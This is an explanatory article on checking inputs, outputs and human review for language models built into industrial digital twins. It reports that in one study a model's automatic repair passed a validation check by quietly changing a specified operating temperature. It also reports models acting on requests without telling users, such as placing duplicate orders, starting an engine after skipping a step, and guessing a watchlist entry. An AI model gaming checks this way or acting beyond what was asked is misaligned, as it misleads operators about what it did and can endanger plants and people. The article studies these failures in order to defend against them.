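# Safeguards for language models in digital twins: checking inputs and human review

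## What a digital twin is and where a language model enters it

A digital twin is a computer model of one particular physical system, such as a production line, a jet engine or a power grid. Data from the system keep the model current, and people or software use it to decide what to do with the system next. The term emerged at NASA around 2010, and much of the early work was in aerospace, where engineers used twins to predict when airframes and engines would need maintenance. The idea has since spread to factories, hospitals, farms and cities.

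Definitions of a digital twin vary by field. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter of a US report on gaps in digital twin research, defines one as a virtual representation that imitates how a particular system is built, the setting it is in and how it behaves, whether that system is natural, engineered or social. The twin must also be "dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", be able to predict, and produce information that "informs decisions that realize value". The definition treats the two-way exchange between the virtual and the physical as central.

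That exchange separates a twin from an ordinary simulation. An engineer can simulate a conveyor from a catalogue, and the simulation will be as good in five years as it is today, because it describes no conveyor in particular. A twin of conveyor 1 in a given hall has to follow that conveyor as the belt wears and technicians swap its sensors, and its predictions feed back into how people run the conveyor. The loop may close in real time, as in the control of a wind farm, or only after each flight, as with an aircraft engine. A twin can therefore drift out of step with its object, which is why NIST's *Validating and Advancement* (2025), a page from the US standards institute, ties the safety of the physical system to continuous validation of the twin. (Social scientists also use "digital twin" for a language model that imitates an individual person, as in Peng, Gui and colleagues' *A Mega-Study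 of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (2025), which is a different use of the term.)

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Building and querying a digital twin both take a lot of skilled labour. A language model lets the operator (the person responsible for the physical system) type a request in ordinary words.

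### One request and five places to go wrong

Ko and Lin (2026), in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, built such a system around four simulated robot lines that sort surgical instruments for a hospital's sterile-supply department. An operator there might type that line 2 should sort the instruments for an urgent operation first, and that the other lines must still meet their throughput targets. A language model may act at five places in the process that ends with a robot arm moving, the first of them before the operator types anything.

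A language model may help build the twin by drafting parts of it from data sheets. In the Stuttgart doctoral thesis *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) reports a test of this on the documentation of 20 industrial components. The models produced 2,259 data elements, which seven people checked by hand. With the best configuration, 79% of the elements could be used without changes, and the rest needed correction. A wrong unit is a typical error. If the twin holds a robot's speed in the wrong unit, it may predict that one arm will clear its neighbour's path in time when the two will collide.

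Next the model interprets the request by turning it into fields that software can process, which specify the line, the instruments, the priority rule and the limits. In Ko and Lin's tests, a mistranslated priority rule reached the simulation. On a real line, the robots would have sorted the wrong instruments first and kept the surgeon waiting.

The language model may then choose and run tools, which are programs such as a data query or a simulation. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a prototype that does this for control-room staff, using a model of the Greek transmission grid with 46 lines and 135 generators. The typical error here is a call that looks fine but does nothing useful. One of Xia's examples is a plan with the step "send alarm email to user" in a system where no program can carry it out, so the alarm is never sent and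 the faulty machine keeps running unattended.

After the simulation finishes, the language model explains the result. It can omit a warning or state a figure that no calculation produced. For example, the simulation might show that line 4 will miss its target, while the summary reports that every line will meet its target. If the operator then approves the change, the hospital could be short of sterile instrument sets by the afternoon.

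Last, the model may propose an action or issue the command for it. In one of the hundred test cases that Xia reports, conveyor C1 had failed to move forward, and the correct response was to alert the supervisor. The model instead produced a command to run the conveyor in reverse, explaining that this might clear a jam. Human raters gave that explanation three points out of five, and a technician might try the same thing. But reversing the conveyor could break the drive if a workpiece were wedged in the belt, and could seriously injure someone whose hand was caught there.

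### Why a fluent or well-formatted answer can be wrong

The usual word for such errors is hallucination. Many people reserve it for confident statements that have no basis in fact or in the input. Xia, Jazdi and Weyrich, in *An Architecture for Integrating Large Language Models with Digital Twins*, use it for any incorrect or undesired output, and they trace it to four causes, which is more helpful to someone who has to fix the thing:

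- The model lacks the knowledge. It may never have met this plant's wiring or this supplier's controller. A stronger model, further training on the plant's data or a lookup tool can help.
- Its output does not match the task or what the user wanted, often because the standing instructions are imprecise. The answer may be correct and still useless.
- The request is ambiguous. "Speed up line 2" gives no amount, and the model has to pick one unless it asks.
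- The task needs more steps of reasoning than the model spends on it. Designers can split the task up or let the model reason for longer before it commits.

Fluent text can still have any of these problems. The model picks words because they are likely, so it may give a likely temperature for a pump that no sensor measured, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone whether the number came from a sensor.

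Checking the format adds only a little more protection. Engineers usually make the model write its output in a fixed structure, and software then checks that the required fields are present and have the right types. The reversed conveyor command would pass this structural check because it followed the system's syntax, with a direction and a number in their places. Catching the error takes a semantic check, which tests whether the output matches what the operator asked for or what the situation calls for. Ko and Lin point out that even a faithful translation of the request may be infeasible, because the equipment cannot do it or because throughput would fall below its limit.

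The models in Xia's test also made more errors on exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors, than on routine cases. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024, gave the correct command in every routine case but in only 41% of exceptions. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 53% on routine cases and 3% on exceptions. Further training on examples from the same production system brought GPT-4o to 100% on both kinds of case and three of the other four models above 90%. The fifth, a Mistral model, rose from 34% to 61% on routine cases and fell from 19% to 9% on exceptions. That fall is weak evidence, since the percentages imply only about 32 exception cases and a difference of three between the two scores. Newer models would surely score higher, but the gap between routine cases and exceptions seems more likely to last because plants naturally have the fewest examples of exceptions.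 Wrong commands also do the most damage in those cases.

### Advice and control

How much this matters depends on how the output is used. The survey *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Digital Twin Modeling* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that recommend a solution to a manager from systems that deploy it directly in the physical plant. Xia and colleagues describe three levels of access. A language model on its own works with text. Connected to a twin, it can also operate other software through the twin's interfaces. Connected through the twin to the automation system, it can read sensors and move machinery. For reliability, they would limit the model to an assistant's role and leave the final check of every result to the user.

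Their group's laboratory work went further. The language model planned production steps for 50 tasks, and the plans ran on real modular equipment while people monitored the experiments. In 88% of cases the plan ran and achieved its goal. That is a good result for a model that only gives advice, but a model that controls equipment would fail on about one plan in eight at that rate. The figure also does not separate plans that simply stopped from plans that did something unwanted.

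Whether a system advises or controls depends on how its output reaches the equipment, and the product's label is a poor guide to this. A model that only edits a schedule is controlling the line if the line's controller uses the schedule without human review. Human approval can also become less effective, because people tend to accept automated recommendations without enough checking (automation bias).

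Government agencies have started to treat the combination as a distinct hazard. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner bodies in the US and six other countries. It covers AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, and concentrates on machine learning, language models and AI agents. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's edition, connecting these to equipment raises more complex safety and security questions than older statistical methods do. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the guidance also calls for training staff against overreliance on AI. An executive at the security vendor Darktrace Federal told the outlet that the guidance urges caution about putting language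 models first in safety decisions, which is a plausible reading, though it comes from a vendor.

### How common each use is, and how much of it is in service

The literature shows roughly which uses of language models in digital twins are most common, but gives no reliable percentages. According to *AgenticTwin* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, most frameworks use the language model to interpret and explain the twin's output, and some use it to generate the twin; the analysis is mostly static or after the fact. *DTScribe* (2026), on generating models for twin reporting, lists other uses, including turning commands into actions, writing simulation code and planning, and describes the work so far as initial. *Digital Twin AI* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey across eleven application domains, describes a much more ambitious role, placing language models and agents in the stage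 at which a twin manages its system autonomously.

*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (Bahrpeyma and Reichelt, 2026) reviewed manufacturing work up to August 2026 and graded its deployment on a five-level scale: simulation only, validation in a high-fidelity twin, physical pilot, production, and certified safety-critical operation. None of the nine works had reached production. Eight had been tested only in simulation, and the ninth had run on small tabletop robots, on a task unrelated to manufacturing.

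The count is limited because the review covers language models combined with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error to coordinate, not digital twins in general. One of the nine works contains no language model. Companies may also be running systems they have never published. Still, the studies of digital twins themselves support the same conclusion. Xia tested laboratory prototypes and simulations, with people watching throughout. Ko and Lin's four sorting lines exist only in software, so by the National Academies' definition they are closer to a simulation than to a twin.

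Ko and Lin ran a 26-billion-parameter model on their own server, and the Greek grid prototype used models of 12 to 35 billion parameters. Plant operators like such models because operating data can stay on site. These models are much weaker than the best commercial systems, so their error rates are probably higher than a leading model's would be, but may be about right for operators who keep everything in-house.

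### Where the safeguards sit

Safeguards can be placed at four points in the path of a request. The first is before the language model, where input-quality verification covers the operator's request and the measurements and documents that the model will read. The second is around the model, where limits restrict which tools it may run and what it may report. The third is after the model, where checks on the output include a trial of the proposal in the twin. The fourth is at the human decision, where an approval gate, which is software, blocks an action until an authorised person accepts it. If a language model built the twin, that twin is reviewed earlier, before any of these safeguards apply.

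Ko and Lin place seven checkpoints along this path, and the work must pass each one before it goes on. The first two check the original request and its required fields. The third checks the structure of the model's output, and the fourth checks its meaning. A simple query can end there. A proposed change continues to simulation, then to a test against throughput and placement limits, and finally to a person who reviews the evidence.

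The reversed conveyor shows that the positions are not interchangeable. Checks before the model would have let the case through, since the fault report was genuine. A structural check would have accepted the command. A rule that withdraws the reverse command while a conveyor is in fault would have stopped it. A trial in the twin would have stopped it only if the twin included the jam, and a reviewer only if the approval screen showed that C1 had just failed.

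## Reviewing a twin that a language model has built

A mistake in the twin carries over into every safeguard that uses it. If a generated twin shows a conveyor feeding the wrong machine, a plan that would jam the real line may pass a simulated trial, and the person who reads the results will have no reason to doubt them. So before anyone relies on a generated twin, someone has to check its structure (which machines there are and how material moves between them), its parameters (numbers such as processing times and buffer sizes) and its bindings (the links between each live data source and the part of the twin it describes).

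Two systems published in 2026 help with different parts of this review. FactoryFlow is designed to make the twin's structure easy to read, and FacProcessTwin pauses for human input when it cannot determine where a live value belongs.

### FactoryFlow's three design rules

FactoryFlow, an open-source program from the Indian Institute of Technology Goa, turns a written description of a factory into a simulation of events such as a part arriving or a buffer filling up. *On Integrating Resilience and Human Oversight into LLM-Assisted Modeling Workflows* (Lekshmi P and Karanjkar, 2026) sets out the three rules behind its design.

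The first rule is to keep the structure apart from the numbers. The language model translates only the description of the structure, which rarely changes. A separate statistical program fits processing times and failure rates to sensor data, while an expert chooses the time window and the kind of distribution. Where sensor data exist, the language model therefore has no need to guess how long a machine takes. The weak point is where the two halves meet, because the statistical program passes its results to whichever component has the matching name. If the language model numbers the machines wrongly, each machine could end up with its neighbour's processing time. (The released version of the statistical program also works only on historical data so far, so its output does not yet follow the plant live.)

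The second rule is to build only from tested parts. The language model picks machines, buffers and conveyors from a library and connects them, but never writes the code that makes a simulated machine work. This limits the kinds of mistake it can make. But a programmer has to extend the library whenever it doesn't cover something a plant does.

The third rule concerns the intermediate representation, the text that the language model writes between the operator's description and the running simulation. A reviewer also reads this text. Lekshmi P and Karanjkar argue that a short description should produce a short representation, however many machines it covers, and they use Python code for this.

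Before it writes any code, the language model lists its assumptions, such as the number of buffers or how parts are routed between two machines. The user then gets the assumptions, the code and a block diagram that software derives from the code. Deriving the diagram from the code matters because a diagram that the language model drew from the description might look right while the code did something else. The user can correct the description, the assumptions or the code and run the process again.

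Once the user accepts the model, software automatically checks it for isolated components, missing connections, missing parameters and broken connection rules. It would make more sense to run these checks before the user's review, so that users don't spend time studying a diagram that the software would reject.

### A grid of 10,000 machines

Lekshmi P and Karanjkar illustrate the third rule with a 100 by 100 grid of machines, each connected to its four nearest neighbours. The description takes one line, but the grid has 10,000 machines and, by their estimate, about 40,000 connections. The exact figure is 19,800 neighbouring pairs, or 39,600 connections if each direction counts separately, because machines at the edges have fewer neighbours.

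A netlist is a format that lists every component and every connection one by one. For this grid it would need about 50,000 entries. A reviewer who spent one second on each would need almost 14 hours. A program can describe the same grid with two short loops, which look like this in plain words:

```
for every row r and column c from 1 to 100:
    create machine (r, c)

for every machine (r, c):
    if c is below 100, connect it to machine (r, c + 1)
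    if r is below 100, connect it to machine (r + 1, c)
```

The Python code that Lekshmi P and Karanjkar print as their example shows why readable code is useful, though perhaps not in the way they intended. Its loop makes 19,800 connections, all pointing right or down. If each connection carries parts in only one direction, as a conveyor does, half of the connections are missing and parts can never move left or up. A reviewer can see this from two lines of code, but in a netlist they would have to notice that 19,800 entries were missing.

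One wrong index in a loop affects every machine in the grid, but an error that appears everywhere is usually easier to find than one wrong entry among 50,000.

Some reviewers do not read Python. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks*, Monks, Harper and colleagues (2026) start from a sketch of a queue, such as patients waiting for a nurse. A language model turns the sketch into a written description, and another step turns the description into structured data. Software checks the data's format, and fixed rules then convert the data into a simulation. Someone who knows the clinic but can't program could correct the written description before the simulation runs. The method worked reliably on eight diagrams, though it covers only a limited class of queues. The structured data also describe the system piece by piece, which suits a clinic but would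 not work for the grid.

### Errors by type and format

Lekshmi P and Karanjkar wrote a correct model of each of 35 factory systems by hand. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model from 2025, a brief and a detailed description of each system and compared the models it built with their own. They sorted the errors into eight types.

| Type of error | Example from the tests |
|---|---|
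| Wrong name | Machines numbered from 0 where the description started at 1 |
| Wrong parameter value | A delay for particular stages overrode a later statement about all machines |
| Invented or missing component | An extra machine, added to satisfy a connection rule |
| Invented or missing connection | Two feedback loops where the description meant one |
| Invented parameter | A routing rule in a form the library does not support |
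| Wrong hierarchy | One entry and exit for a whole grid instead of one for each row |
| Python syntax error | None in any test |
| Broken library rule | One buffer feeding several machines where the library allows one |

Software can catch a syntax error or a broken library rule. The second feedback loop is harder to catch because the library allows it and many real factories have two such loops. Only someone who knows this factory, or who compares the diagram with the description, will see that it should not be there.

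The comparison between formats covers only a few of the systems, and the exact counts are patchy.

| System | Netlist entries | Errors with a netlist | Errors with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machines in a line | 13 | 0 | No count given |
| A line with extra buffers | No count given | 10 | 2 |
| 100 machines in a line | Over 205 | No count given | Almost none |
| 112 components, 165 connections | 278 | 10 invented components, 7 invented connections and many invented parameters | No count given, but substantially fewer |

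Only one row has a number on both sides, and the results come from one language model and were not averaged over repeated runs. They suggest that Python helps but do not show by how much. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes in long lists, but the reviewer would still have to read the list, so the case for a compact format does not depend much on the error counts.

Irregular layouts caused more errors than large ones. The language model built the line of 100 machines almost perfectly but made more errors on a 10 by 10 grid with some machines missing. In another system, the description placed something "between the 2nd and 4th machine", and the language model replaced a machine instead of inserting one. More detailed descriptions generally lowered the total number of errors but led to more hierarchy errors and more broken library rules. The paper is inconsistent about naming errors, which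 fall with more detail in one passage and rise in another. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with irregular features, such as gaps in a grid, feedback loops and machines outside the main flow.

For an earlier version of FactoryFlow, Lekshmi P and Karanjkar (2025), in *Bridging Expertise and Automation*, put the time for checking the diagram at 2–3 minutes for 10 machines in a line, 4–5 minutes for 100 machines in ten similar lines, and 8–9 minutes for 100 machines with 145 irregular connections. Throughput in the irregular model differed from the reference by 2.4%, compared with 0.25% or less in the other two. Even at nine minutes, a reviewer of that model has about two seconds for each machine or connection, and the study did not measure how many errors a person finds at that speed.

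### Models that run but give wrong answers

Another way to check a generated model is to run it and see whether it finishes. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) measured how well this works in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, made 243 attempts to build factory simulations. Of these, 207 produced a model that behaved like the researchers' own reference model, and six ran out of budget. The other 30 produced models that ran normally but gave wrong answers, so checking that a model could be built and would run caught none of them.

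In one task, the description mentioned that demand had doubled, but the starting model already included the increase. The language model doubled demand again in all nine attempts. In two other attempts, it read minutes as hours, so the simulated line produced a sixtieth of the correct output.

The researchers also wrote eight checks on behaviour, such as that no part vanishes inside the model and that no worker stays busy while their station is stopped. These flagged 16 of the 30 wrong models and 21 of the 207 correct ones. Fifteen of the 16 wrong models shared a single mistake, which the researchers already knew about when they wrote the checks, and the other was flagged by a false alarm unrelated to its actual fault. No check detected a doubled demand or a wrong unit, because a model with such a fault is still internally consistent.

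The researchers got a similar result when they planted 45 errors. The build-and-run check found 4 of them, the behaviour checks found 11, and a comparison with the reference model found 32. So although Dziuba, Egorova and colleagues report in *Digital Twin Builder* that their system passed 100% of structural tests, a buyer can learn little from that figure alone about whether the twin matches the plant.

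Air-conditioning twins have the same problem. In *A four-level executable validation protocol for evaluating LLM-generated topology specifications*, Joo, Han and colleagues (2026) had eight language models specify 14 systems, five times each, with up to three rounds of repair. They graded each attempt on whether the file was valid, whether the twin could be built, whether the simulation settled into a steady state, and whether that state matched a hidden reference. They counted it as a match if its temperatures, humidity and airflow fell within the range produced by varying the reference's equipment sizes by 20%.

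In at least 98.6% of trials, seven of the eight models produced a twin that could be built. Their twins matched the reference in 50.0% to 98.6% of trials. In one system, wrong twins settled at temperatures up to 13 °C away from the reference. The eighth model, which had 9 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own workstation, matched in 7.1% of trials. A 27-billion-parameter model, about the size that Ko and Lin used, matched in 61.4%, so a plant that keeps everything in-house has more to review.

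In 93 of the 188 failed trials, the twin built and settled, but in the wrong state. The language models were arguably not at fault in 39 of these, where they chose a large heater and the reference had a standard one, because the instructions allowed both. A reviewer should expect such mismatches wherever the documents leave a choice open.

Automatic repair can also hide a fault. When a twin fell outside the accepted range, the language model received an error message that included the range. In one trial, the model kept an oversized heater and lowered its heating fluid from the specified 142 °C to 117 °C. That brought the exhaust air into range and the twin passed, although it now described different operating conditions. Joo and colleagues found that in 13 of 372 passes, the operating values no longer matched the description. A simple script can compare the two and should run after every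 repair.

Running the language model several times and trusting the majority would not have solved the demand problem, since all nine attempts agreed. Comparison with an independent model is more useful and can even expose errors in the reference. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild a published simulation of a welding workshop. Three versions all ran about 6% slower than the expert-built original because one step in the original occupied the wrong crane. After the researchers corrected this error, new versions matched the original to within 1%.

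A plant building its first twin usually has no reference model, but it can check the twin against its own records. Running last month's orders through the twin and comparing the output with what the plant produced would expose a doubled demand or a wrong unit almost at once. The comparison should cover more than output, because the mistake behind 15 of the 30 wrong models left throughput and queues correct and changed only how busy the operator appeared to be (94% of the time instead of 88%). A manager who used that twin to decide on staffing might have hired someone unnecessarily.

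### FacProcessTwin's three checkpoints

A model with the right structure still needs live data. Servers in a plant publish measurements as tags, each of which is a single value such as a temperature, and the name of a tag may not reveal where the sensor is. If the twin links a tag to the wrong step, it displays a believable number in the wrong place, and people may not notice for weeks. (A sensor that belongs to the right step but measures badly is a separate problem.)

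Pulse, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *FacProcessTwin*, describe a system that builds twins of food production from a plant's written procedures. The language model reads the documents and proposes steps and bindings, and ordinary software makes every change. The work stops for a person at three checkpoints:

1. The operator chooses which production process to model, since one document may cover many products.
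2. The operator approves a diagram of the steps before the system binds any tags.
3. The operator answers a question when the system cannot tell which tag belongs to a step.

One example of the third checkpoint comes from sterilisation. The server publishes two temperatures, and either could be the one in the holding tube, where the product has to stay hot long enough to be safe. The system prompts the operator to identify the correct one.

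The researchers tested FacProcessTwin on 16 processes from one Australian food manufacturer, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. The system found 214 of the 225 steps and added 10 that did not belong. For one frozen product, it left out peeling and washing. It got the order of the steps exactly right in 8 of the 16 processes and carried over 96.4% of the control-point labels, which mark the steps that matter for food safety. The missing steps and wrong labels were still in the twins that the researchers scored, so the test gives no evidence that approving the diagram catches them.

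The system took an average of 5.2 minutes per process, compared with 31.8 minutes by hand. The manual figure comes from one person, so the saving is only a rough estimate. Still, the plant could spend the more than 25 minutes saved per process on review.

### Why the 0% error rate proves little

To test the third checkpoint, Pulse and colleagues compared the full system with a version without the human step. The processes contained 20 ambiguous tags, where two candidates were possible for the same step. The version without the human step bound all 20 and got 15 wrong (75%). The full system sent all 20 to the operator, and the reported error rate was 0%.

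The language model's 75% error rate is worse than chance, since tossing a coin between two candidates would get about half of the tags wrong. The 20 tags came from processes in the same document, so they are hardly 20 independent tests, but the result is still a good reason not to let this model guess.

The figure is 0% because the system passed every difficult question to an operator, and any system that did this would score the same. Pulse and colleagues acknowledge that the figure is near zero by design, and they leave a study with operators to future work. The plant needs to know how often the finished binding is right. That depends on the operators' answers, which nobody tested. If operators chose correctly nine times out of ten, 2 of the 20 bindings would be wrong. Those two might be harder to find later, because the records would show that a person had confirmed them.

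An operator is also more likely to answer correctly if the question comes with evidence. For example, "Is T1 or T2 the holding-tube temperature?" is hard to answer from memory, but would be much easier with recent readings from both sensors and a drawing of where they are installed.

On tags with no such ambiguity, accuracy was 90.0% with the human step and 89.4% without it. The human step therefore made little difference here, and the system still got about one in ten tags wrong.

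### The cooker that nobody asked about

The system also made bindings that it should not have, without asking anyone. The plant's server published tags for two cookers, but each process used only one of them, and the written procedures did not specify which. The system bound the tags of both, which produced 32 bindings to cookers that the processes did not use.

The check missed this because it tested only whether a tag fitted a step, and a temperature from either cooker fits the cooking step. It did not test which physical machine was in use, so it found no ambiguity and the operator was not asked.

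This explains the lowest score in the study. Precision is the share of the bindings made that were correct. The system made all 92 bindings that the twins needed, plus the 32 extra ones:

92 ÷ (92 + 32) = 92 ÷ 124 = 74.2%

The system made all 92 of the needed bindings, so its recall was 100%. The cooker server had 4 tags and the pasteuriser server had 15. Four processes used both servers and twelve used only the cooker server, which gives 4 × 19 + 12 × 4 = 124 available tags, the same as the number of bindings the system made. It therefore seems to have attached every available tag. A system that does this will never miss a tag it needs, so the perfect recall does not show that it can identify which tags to leave out.

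The extra bindings could do harm by hiding a fault. Suppose cooker 1 is making soup and its heating fails, while cooker 2 is hot from making something else. The twin shows both temperatures at the cooking step, and the one from cooker 2 looks fine. Pulse and colleagues write that the language model's errors surface at a checkpoint, "never as a silently corrupted graph". The 32 extra bindings are hard to reconcile with that claim.

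They suggest connecting the system to the plant's production records, which would show which cooker a process uses. A simpler safeguard would be to stop whenever tags from two machines are assigned to a step that uses only one. The operator would then have one more question to answer per process, and the answers would probably have removed all 32.

### Questions to ask before accepting a generated twin

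- What did the language model assume, and who confirmed it? The list should include every choice that the documents left open, such as the size of a heater or the cooker in use.
- Do the totals match the plant? The reviewer should count machines, connections and bindings against an equipment list. A total of 124 bindings where the plant needs 92 is a warning that takes a minute to find.
- Can a reviewer follow one product from start to finish? This includes rework, feedback loops and the way back for empty pallets. It is best to begin with the irregular parts of the layout.
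- What units do the numbers have, and does the model already include any change that the description mentions?
- Which physical machine does each live value come from? Where it is safe, someone should change something on the machine and see which number in the twin moves. Safety-critical tags should come first.
- Does the twin reproduce a period that the plant has already recorded, using data that played no part in building it? The comparison should include queues and how busy people and machines were.
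- Did an automatic repair change any value that the description specified?
- What would send the twin back for another review? A new machine or a rerouted conveyor should, but FactoryFlow's module for detecting such changes is still under development, so for now somebody has to remember to report them.

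## Checking the user's request

Even an accurate twin will simulate the wrong thing if the request is wrong or the language model misreads it. Six checks can catch this. They work best in the order of the table below, because ordinary software can do most of the early ones almost instantly, and there is no point in asking an operator for details of a job the system can't do.

When a check fails, the system can reject the request, ask a question, or restate what it understood and wait for the operator to confirm. Rejection protects the equipment, but the operator has to start again, and someone with an urgent tray to fill may look for a way around the system. A question adds one exchange. A restatement takes a few seconds to read on every request, and people who have confirmed a hundred correct ones will probably stop reading them.

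| Check | Example of a failure | Response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system support the request? | It names an instrument that the line cannot handle | Reject, and list what the system can do | The operator has to do the job another way |
| Are the required fields present? | "Speed up line 2", with no amount | Ask for the missing field only | One exchange |
| Are the values and units allowed? | A target of minus 20 instruments an hour, or a delay of "5" | Reject an impossible value; ask for a missing unit | Some retyping |
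| Do any parts contradict each other? | "Change line 1 only" and "apply this to all lines" | Ask which part is right | One exchange, with more to read |
| Does it have more than one reading? | "Do the urgent set first", when two sets are urgent | Ask if the readings lead to different actions; otherwise restate | Too many questions annoy people |
| Does the structured version keep the meaning? | "Everything except scissors first" becomes "first come, first served" | Restate for confirmation | Reading time on every request |

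### Ko and Lin's test of the whole workflow

Ko and Lin call their workflow Propose-Verify-Decide. Their language model, Gemma 4, turns the request into a structured requirement, and the system generates three candidate strategies from it. Software simulates all three, discards any that break a mandatory limit, and ranks the rest by how well they meet the throughput target. The operator accepts, revises or cancels the top-ranked strategy.

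They tested this on 28 cases and used two further records to study the model's output on its own. The table covers all 30.

| Checkpoint | What it checks | Cases | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | Whether the input is valid | 30 | 22 |
| CP1 | Intent and required fields | 30 | 26 |
| CP2 | Structure of the output | 12 | 12 |
| CP3 | Meaning of the output | 27 | 14 |
| CP4 | Whether the simulation ran and produced evidence | 9 | 7 |
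| CP5 | Throughput, placement and other limits | 7 | 4 |
| CP6 | Final human review | 4 | 4 |

A fail at CP0 means the request was invalid, not that the system made an error. The researchers graded some checkpoints afterwards from saved records, so a case that failed CP3 may already have gone on to simulation.

The system behaved as expected in 18 of the 28 cases (64%). It correctly handled 3 of 8 change requests, 5 of 9 queries, 7 of 8 deliberately invalid inputs, and all three cases on simulation evidence and record-keeping. In seven of the ten failures, the system misread the request or missed a problem with it. Two others failed because the simulation evidence was incomplete, and one because an answer left out a value.

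Ten requests called for a new strategy, and eight of them reached simulation. Three ended with a recommendation. In one, the operator wanted at least 90 instruments an hour from line 1, and the chosen strategy reached 91.6. The system correctly turned down two requests, including one for 120 instruments an hour on every line, because no candidate met the throughput limits. It withheld a recommendation in two cases with incomplete evidence. The eighth request involved the mistranslated priority rule described below. On average, 97.5% of the instruments checked for position were within 6 cm of their target, but that excludes instruments whose check never finished.

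The first useful reply took 13 seconds on average, simulation took 164 seconds, and the whole process took 608 seconds, or about ten minutes. That is acceptable for planning the next shift but too slow for responding to a jam.

Seven successes in eight is a small sample, so the true interception rate could plausibly be below 50% or close to 100%. The researchers typed the requests, played the operator and judged the results, so the study doesn't show how a tired technician would phrase them. They also did the final review, and two of the four cases that passed it shared one simulation run.

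### Unsupported, incomplete and impossible requests

Language models seem particularly bad at recognising that they cannot do something. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes tests in which researchers removed a function that the user's request needed. In one, a user wanted to buy shares, and an 8-billion-parameter model called the missing order function anyway, with all the right details. When the researchers restored the function at the next turn, the model placed the order again, creating a duplicate. The same thing happened in 92.3% of the 78 audited failures of this kind.

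Another small model, Qwen3-8B, correctly prompted for the number of litres when a driver wanted fuel without giving an amount. But when the refuelling function was missing, it skipped that step without telling the driver and started the engine. Larger models should do better, but plant operators don't need to rely on that, because software can compare each request with a list of the functions, lines and instruments that exist.

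Ko and Lin's system caught one unsupported instrument but missed another. When the operator asked for "unicorn clamps", the system asked which lines the operator meant. A system should check that the instrument is supported before asking about missing fields, so that operators don't spend time completing a request that can never run.

The system also has to determine whether the operator wants to change something or only view it. In three cases it mistook a query for a change request. In one of these, the operator asked to see a table of requirements, and the system sent the request into the approval process for a production change. If the intent is unclear, treating the request as a query is safer because reading data changes nothing.

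Required fields are easier to check because designers can list them in advance. Ko and Lin require the operator's identifier, a reason, the lines concerned and the change itself. Their system correctly asked for the missing identifier in one case and the missing reason in another. *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a model that guessed instead. A user asked it to add a company's stock to a watchlist but forgot to name the company, and the model added Apple. When the user then named Zeta Corp, the model added that too but left Apple on the list. In a factory, a guess like this could leave a change in force on the wrong production line even after the operator had named the right one.

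The invalid input that got through was a throughput target for line "-2", although the system rejected a negative throughput target in another case. The request stopped only because the test script cancelled it, and the automatic grading still marked the case as a pass. Checking the line number against a list of the four valid ones would have caught the error. The system should probably then ask which line the operator meant, because "line -2" and "line-2" differ by one space and the operator may well have meant line 2. If the software silently removed the minus sign, it would be right most of the time, but nobody would know when it was wrong.

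Checks on allowed values take little computation and give the same result every time. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, for example, describes software that rejects impossible timestamps before any tool runs. But these checks can't catch a plausible number in the wrong unit. In Ko and Lin's simulation, the time for a person to reach a stopped robot defaults to one second. If an operator types "arrival time 5", that could mean five seconds or five minutes, and a range wide enough for real delays will accept either. The system should ask for the unit, or at least show it when restating the request.

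### Contradictions and double readings

If a request contradicts itself, the operator should decide which part to keep. Ko and Lin's system caught the only such request in their test, which named conflicting lines.

A request can also conflict with a limit that someone set earlier, which is harder to see from the text. One operator asked line 2 to sort knife handles. The model translated this correctly, but none of the candidate strategies could do it within the existing throughput limit, and the conflict only showed up in simulation. The system kept the limit and rejected the candidates, which is the right default. It should also tell the operator which limit caused the rejection, so that they can ask whoever set it to change it.

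No designer can list every ambiguous sentence, and the system shouldn't ask about all of them, because most ambiguities don't matter. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom ask when someone's wording is ambiguous. When they do ask a question, they have often already acted and want to know whether they got it right. Acting first would be reckless on a real line, but in a twin the system can safely simulate the most likely reading and then ask whether that was what the operator wanted. At Ko and Lin's speeds this takes over two minutes, so asking first is better when the two readings are easy to put into words.

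The system should generally ask the operator to clarify a request only when its possible readings lead to different actions. For example, "Do the urgent set first" needs clarification only if two sets are urgent. The system can check this in the twin, so it needs to ask much less often. If two sets are urgent, it should show both and let the operator choose. Forcing the model to choose can lead to bad results, as it did with FacProcessTwin's ambiguous tags.

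### Whether language models notice and ask

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten language models 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous (e.g. "Who was the president?"). When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, they almost always answered it, and even the models that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant documents made them ask for clarification even less often.

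The models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so the recognition figures make them look better at spotting ambiguity than they are. All ten models are old (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the best). But the effect of documents matters for a digital twin, because the model usually receives a lot of plant data with the request, and that data may make a vague request look answerable.

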